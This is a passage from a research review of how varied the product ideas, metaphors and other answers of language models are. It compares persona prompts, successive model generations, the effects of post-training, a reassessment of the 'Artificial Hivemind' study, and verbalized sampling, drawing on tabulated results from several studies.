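The choice of measure accounts for much of the disagreement between studies in which personas matched people and studies in which they fell short. Deng and colleagues' ordinary personas give very different answers depending on the score:

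| GPT-4o, 990 ideas | No persona | Ordinary personas | People | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category combinations | 89 | 208 | 208 | 100% |
| Unique concepts | 47.8% | 97.9% | 98.8% | 98% |
| Mean category distance | 2.05 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 93% |
| Centre diversity | 6.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 34% |

On centre diversity, the persona pool reaches 73 per cent of the human score. Dong and Yakura's best model reached 75 per cent on the same kind of score. The match is partly luck, because the two teams used different embedding models, and the same personas reached 85 and 91 per cent on the two newer embedding models that Deng and colleagues tested. Still, a pool that matches people on categories can score about a quarter lower on centre diversity, so part of the shortfall in the metaphor result needs no special explanation.

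The type of description probably matters too, and the evidence suggests that variety among the personas matters more than vividness. The best-controlled test is Wharton's, which kept the model, task and measure the same. Ideas from near-identical business student personas had a similarity of 0.309, barely lower than the 0.321 for GPT-4o with no persona. Student personas with varied backgrounds produced much more varied ideas, and also beat the more vivid Mars colonists and sentient clouds.

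Dong and Yakura's personas may have been too similar to one another. Two men of the same age with similar degrees and incomes get almost the same prompt, even if one is a falconer and the other sells insurance. Dong and Yakura cite earlier findings that models understate the differences within a demographic group. The similarity of the personas plausibly explains part of the shortfall, but nobody has tested this by adding occupations and interests to the same 644 personas.

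People may still do better than models on metaphors because they can draw on their own memories of bad meals and messy rooms. That can't explain why a model would do worse with a persona than without one, because that comparison doesn't involve people.

The absence of chain-of-thought prompting doesn't explain the conflicting results either, because both teams that measured large gains from personas on product ideas did so without it. Its absence might explain some of the shortfall on metaphors, even though chain-of-thought prompting alone hardly changes a session's first idea. When Deng and colleagues added it to ordinary personas, the first ideas of ten sessions covered 15.10 categories instead of 13.05 on gpt-5.6-sol, and 15.03 instead of 14.11 on the Gemini model. People's first ideas covered 14.29.

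None of this explains the circular-economy data, in which random personas made GPT-4's ideas more alike in all four comparisons:

| Pairwise similarity | No persona | Random persona | Expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs, one conversation | 0.465 | 0.560 | 0.448 |
| Needs, independent runs | 0.582 | 0.642 | 0.568 |
| Solutions, one conversation | 0.562 | 0.620 | 0.559 |
| Solutions, independent runs | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.618 |

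Random personas also made the ideas more alike every time on Terwiesch and colleagues' other two measures. Each condition has only 30 ideas, but the rise from 0.465 to 0.560 is too large to attribute to chance. Expert personas made little difference. Asking for something different each time within one conversation increased variety more than either kind of persona, and Boussioux and colleagues found that this instruction also made the ideas more novel without lowering their value.

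The choice of personas may be partly responsible. The magazine Entrepreneur gives executive, manager and entrepreneur as examples of the 100 personas in the experiment. If those are typical, the set was closer to the near-identical business students than to the Zumba student and the ink chemist. But the narrow personas at Wharton merely failed to help, while the ones in this experiment did harm.

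Something else must have made the ideas more similar, and it may have been shared wording. A hundred business personas might pitch different ventures in the same management language, which would raise embedding similarity even if the ventures were no more alike. The older model could also be the cause, since GPT-4 in 2023 may have written like the same generic professional whatever persona it was given. Terwiesch and colleagues could easily check the wording explanation, because they have both these ideas and the prompt they used to rewrite the student products.

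## Whether newer models need more help or less

Random personas backfired only in the circular-economy data, which came from the GPT-4 of 2023, so newer models might need less help. The two teams that have compared generations of models reached different conclusions. Terwiesch and colleagues found that most later models produce more varied product ideas than the original GPT-4, and see this as early evidence that better models partly solve the problem. Deng and colleagues found that separate sessions of gpt-5.6-sol start much closer together than sessions of GPT-4o, and warn that gains in general capability may make convergence worse.

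### Nine models on the student brief

Terwiesch and colleagues gave the $50 student brief to eight models besides the original GPT-4.

| Model | Release | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.585 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 0.700 |
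| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.752 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.752 |
| Students | | 0.773 |

Seven of the eight later models beat the original GPT-4, but scores didn't rise steadily from one release to the next. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model from June 2023, did as well as the GPT-4o of August 2024. The scores of OpenAI's models fell with each release after April 2024, from 0.756 to 0.679 to 0.495.

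Much of the apparent progress therefore depends on how badly the original GPT-4 did, and the test conditions were different. The original GPT-4 wrote ten ideas at a time at a temperature of 0.7, while the later models wrote batches of 100 at their default settings. Temperature probably explains little of the gap, since raising it from 0 to 1 increased GPT-4o's score by only 0.061. Rerunning the original GPT-4 with the newer procedure would show how much the rest of the procedure matters.

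The small reasoning model o3-mini scored lowest and repeatedly suggested desk organisers. Reasoning can't fully explain its low score, because DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version of V3, scored higher than V3.

The score also does not reflect how creative o3-mini's single answers are. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave 14 models two standard creativity tests in February and March 2025. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best on the test that asks for new uses for everyday objects. All 14 models beat the average person on that test, but only 0.28 per cent of their responses reached the level of the top tenth of people. The paper found no sign that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months.

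### First ideas on the fitness brief

Deng and colleagues' comparison covers later models. The table gives their results for the default prompt.

| Default prompt | GPT-4o | gemini-3.1-pro-preview | gpt-5.6-sol | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories in ten first ideas | 8.71 | 9.14 | 4.22 | 14.29 |
| Combinations in 100 ideas from ten sessions | 39.5 | 29.4 | 31.0 | 59.2 |
| Slope within a session | 1.023 | 0.895 | 0.992 | 1.020 |
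| Centre diversity of all 990 ideas | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 11.6 |

The first ideas from ten sessions of gpt-5.6-sol cover only 4.22 categories, while ten identical ideas would cover 3. Most of the sessions must therefore open with nearly the same kind of product.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the lack of knowledge partitioning is growing as models advance. For first ideas, the evidence comes from only one of the two newer models, since the Gemini model's first ideas were slightly more varied than GPT-4o's. In groups of ten whole sessions, both newer models produced about a quarter fewer combinations than GPT-4o. But both scored higher than GPT-4o on centre diversity, an embedding score. Terwiesch and colleagues also used an embedding score, so the choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement.

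### How both findings can be true

The two teams also looked at different parts of a model's output. Terwiesch and colleagues drew their ideas from long lists, in which a model can avoid repeating itself. Deng and colleagues' first-idea score uses only first ideas, which make up 1 per cent of a list of 100.

Long lists can even hide complete repetition between sessions. Suppose 20 sessions all wrote identical lists of 100 varied products. Two ideas drawn from different sessions would match only one time in a hundred, so the repetition would lower the pool's diversity score by only about 1 per cent. But if 20 users each read only the first item on their list, they would all get the same idea.

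West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found the same contrast in a much simpler task. They asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. The post-trained chat version of Llama 3.1 answered "7" most of the time. When they asked for ten numbers in one reply, every model used the numbers much more evenly.

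The lists were still not random. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats, but the post-trained models most often produced none. They had learned to avoid what they had just written, which makes a list more varied but doesn't help someone who wants one answer that differs from everyone else's.

The two studies also barely overlap in time. They share only one model, GPT-4o, in different versions, and the newest model Terwiesch and colleagues tested dates from February 2025. The variety of ideas could have risen until then and fallen afterwards, but three models in one study and nine in the other are too few to establish a trend.

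### More help, and more gain from it

Deng and colleagues' results suggest that the newer models need more help and benefit more from it. The two newer models' default pools contained fewer combinations than GPT-4o's, but the combined prompts brought all three models to about the same number, tripling the count for GPT-4o and roughly quadrupling it for the newer two.

The choice of persona mattered less on the newer models. Ordinary personas beat creative ones by 44 combinations on GPT-4o, 26 on gpt-5.6-sol and 19 on the Gemini model. On both newer models, the two kinds of persona gave equally varied first ideas, and creative personas were slightly ahead on mean distance. Deng and colleagues suggest that newer models follow instructions more closely and so take on any persona more fully, including a famous founder's.

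Creative personas make the newer models' ideas less varied within each session. They cut gpt-5.6-sol's slope from 0.992 to 0.815 and the Gemini model's from 0.895 to 0.641, but had no clear effect on GPT-4o's. A newer model that answers as the founder of a yoga-clothing company, for example, is more likely to keep suggesting yoga clothing. The case for adding chain-of-thought prompting to personas is therefore at least as strong for these models as for GPT-4o.

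Someone who types a bare request will probably get a more predictable answer from gpt-5.6-sol than from GPT-4o, but a firm with a good set of prompts loses almost nothing by upgrading.

### What post-training does to variety

Deng and colleagues suggest that post-training is the cause. They think developers now put more weight on reliability, following instructions and long tasks that a model carries out by itself, and that this may pull sessions towards the same likely openings. They did not test this. Other researchers have compared models before and after post-training, but not for product ideas.

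Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, look for the cause in the ratings developers collect. They argue that people who compare two answers systematically favour the more familiar text, a habit the paper calls typicality bias. A model trained on these ratings will favour familiar answers too.

West and Potts's poetry contests support the same conclusion. They compared the base model of Llama 3.1, which has had no post-training, with versions post-trained in different ways. The base model and two of the post-trained versions, each with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), wrote four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People then compared pairs of poems on originality, pleasantness or personal preference.

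The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests and never the most pleasant. People's preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08), so a developer who trains on such preferences would reward pleasant poems. Each contest had only 15 poems, and originality describes a single poem rather than the diversity of a pool.

The random-number results bear more directly on collective diversity, because each answer came from a separate request. Base models' answers deviated from an even spread by about a tenth as much as post-trained models' answers, or less. But "7" was already the base models' most common answer, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. Models with 70 billion parameters did worse than those with 8 billion.

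A language model processes text through a stack of layers. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) puts some layers from the pretrained model back into its post-trained version. On open-ended questions, these hybrids gave a wider range of answers than the fully post-trained models in all three model families, and the answers stayed accurate. This is good evidence that post-training suppresses variety that the model had at the end of pretraining.

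### Tracing sameness back to the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the answers models give most often come from pretraining, and that post-training mostly reveals and strengthens them. They therefore doubt that developers could restore variety by changing how they post-train. West also co-wrote the paper on random numbers and poems.

The first test used two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers publish versions from each stage of post-training. Each version answered 100 open-ended questions 50 times. Answers were already very similar after the first stage, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. The later stages, which train on preferences and on checkable results, made the answers only a little more similar. So human preferences can't be the main source of similarity in these models,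 which counts against typicality bias as a full explanation.

Next, they ran the first stage themselves on a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters. The training set had 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics in the test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The model still developed a favourite comparison for every topic except hope.

Fortier and colleagues then tried to change the favourites by adding one metaphor per topic to the training set. Where the added metaphor was already the model's favourite, its share of answers rose to between 48 and 92 per cent. Where it was the sixth most common, its share stayed between 1 and 12 per cent. The model did not adopt food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, and time remained a river in 48 per cent of answers. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only when the researchers repeated it five to seven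 times.

Finally, the researchers tested base models directly. Asked to complete a sentence about time, the Llama model compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put a cheerful assistant's opening, "Sure! Happy to help", before the same sentence, 87 per cent of its answers compared time to a river. Two other base models compared time to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent of answers.

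This is strong evidence that the favourites exist before post-training, at least for metaphors. It is weaker evidence that pretraining makes sameness inevitable, because the same base model gave varied output under a plain prompt. The opening words seem to select which part of its knowledge the model draws on. In another of Fortier and colleagues' tests, showing the model nature-themed examples shifted its comparisons towards mist, seeds and fog. This effect may be why personas work, and it is very close to Deng and colleagues' account of personas as cues.

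Another possible reason an assistant's opening has this effect is that recent pretraining text includes a lot of writing by chatbots, from which a base model may have learned how assistants describe time. Some of the sameness would then come from the post-training of earlier models. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining text, but they suspect that one of their three base models, Qwen3, had seen more assistant-like writing.

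Neither paper explains gpt-5.6-sol's narrow start. To test Deng and colleagues' suggestion, someone would have to compare that model with its base model, or compare successive post-training recipes on one base model.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its reassessment

Much of the worry that models from different companies give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 models by Jiang and colleagues that Deng and colleagues cite. In its best-known example, 25 models each gave 50 answers to a request for a metaphor involving time. The paper reports that the 1,250 answers form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. It also reports that one model's answers to the same prompt usually have an average similarity above 0.8, and concludes that developers need to change how they train models.

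In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues rechecked these claims in September 2026. They collected 9,000 new metaphors from 15 more recent models on 12 topics and reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models.

The answers about time contained one dominant comparison and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. In the original data, 90.2 per cent of answers mention a river and only 3.3 per cent mention weaving. Time was also an unusually favourable example, because each model's answers were more alike on it than on any of the other 11 topics.

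Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to one question will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2 per cent of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. The effect is real, but much smaller than the original comparison implies.

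The same objection applies to part of Fortier and colleagues' evidence. They used the same embedding model and took their questions from the same collection. Most of their average similarities after the first stage of post-training were above 0.7, which is about the score that embedding model gives even to different ideas. Their counts of rivers and sandwiches don't have this problem.

A reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues also makes Jiang and colleagues' findings easier to reconcile with the Wharton result that ideas from different companies' models differed about as much as two students' ideas did. Jiang and colleagues' test of similarity between models takes the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to a prompt and counts how many models wrote them. The count was about 8. It would be 1 if each model kept to its own style, and about 22 if the answers didn't depend on which model wrote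 them.

Most importantly, the original study has no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a hundred people asked today might well do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The suspected share is far higher than the 4 per cent that audits have found on Prolific.

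The reassessment provides little evidence on whether newer models are more alike. The river appears in 80.5 per cent of answers from the 15 more recent models, slightly less than in answers from the original 43. But the older set contains only models with downloadable weights, and the two prompts differ by a word. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, about the same as in the original study.

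Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the remedy has to come from training. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor prompt, and all of them made answers more varied on embedding measures. The best told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers whose idea could be identified, the share using a topic's most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35. The number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on a measure that discounts rare ideas, but chance could easily explain that change.

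This is a modest success, possibly because every session got the same poet. Nothing in the design made the sessions differ from each other, as giving each its own persona would have.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, another remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for several answers at once, each with the model's estimate of its probability. The version that *Gacha Decoding* (2026) uses as a baseline tells the model to sample at random from the full range of possible answers. The hope is that a model that has learned to give one typical answer can still produce others.

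Listing several answers in one reply helps even without probabilities, as the random numbers showed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities, with a plain request for as many answers as possible, on questions that have many right answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2 per cent with verbalized sampling. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4 per cent with the plain request and 93.8 per cent with verbalized sampling. Because of these results, the paper left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments.

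Verbalized sampling also doesn't automatically make separate sessions differ. If a model lists a smart water bottle with a probability of 0.4, and each user picks one answer at random according to the stated probabilities, about 40 per cent of users who get that list will end up with the bottle. The pool of ideas becomes more varied only if the stated probabilities are spread more evenly than the model's usual answers, or if users deliberately choose unlikely answers. Choosing unlikely answers may lower quality, since some ideas are unlikely because they are bad.

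How verbalized sampling compares with a group of people at generating ideas is still an open question. Deng and colleagues, Terwiesch and colleagues, and Dong and Yakura all compared models with human pools, but none of them used verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* and *Not All Layers Need Tuning* compared it only with other ways of using models. The obvious experiment is to have each persona session list ten ideas with probabilities, then compare the number of combinations with the number in Deng and colleagues' human pool.

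### Which models the comparisons with people cover

None of those three teams tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Google's Gemini 4. The finding that combined prompting surpasses people comes from tests of GPT-4o, gemini-3.1-pro-preview and gpt-5.6-sol, which Deng and colleagues ran in August 2026. The finding that models come close to people without surpassing them comes from models released between March 2023 and February 2025. The shortfall on metaphors that Dong and Yakura found comes from GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b.

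The results for gpt-5.6-sol also come from its low reasoning-effort setting, which limits how long the model works on a problem before it answers. With more time, it might consider several products and reject the most obvious one, or settle even more firmly on one product. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini don't clearly show which is more likely, since one of these reasoning models was among the most varied on the student brief and the other was the least varied.

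Testing a newer model would take little work. Deng and colleagues have made their labelled ideas and sorting prompt available, so another team could reuse the human pool and collect ideas only from the new model. Running 99 default sessions at both low and high reasoning effort would show whether the narrow start is specific to gpt-5.6-sol or has carried over to its successors.
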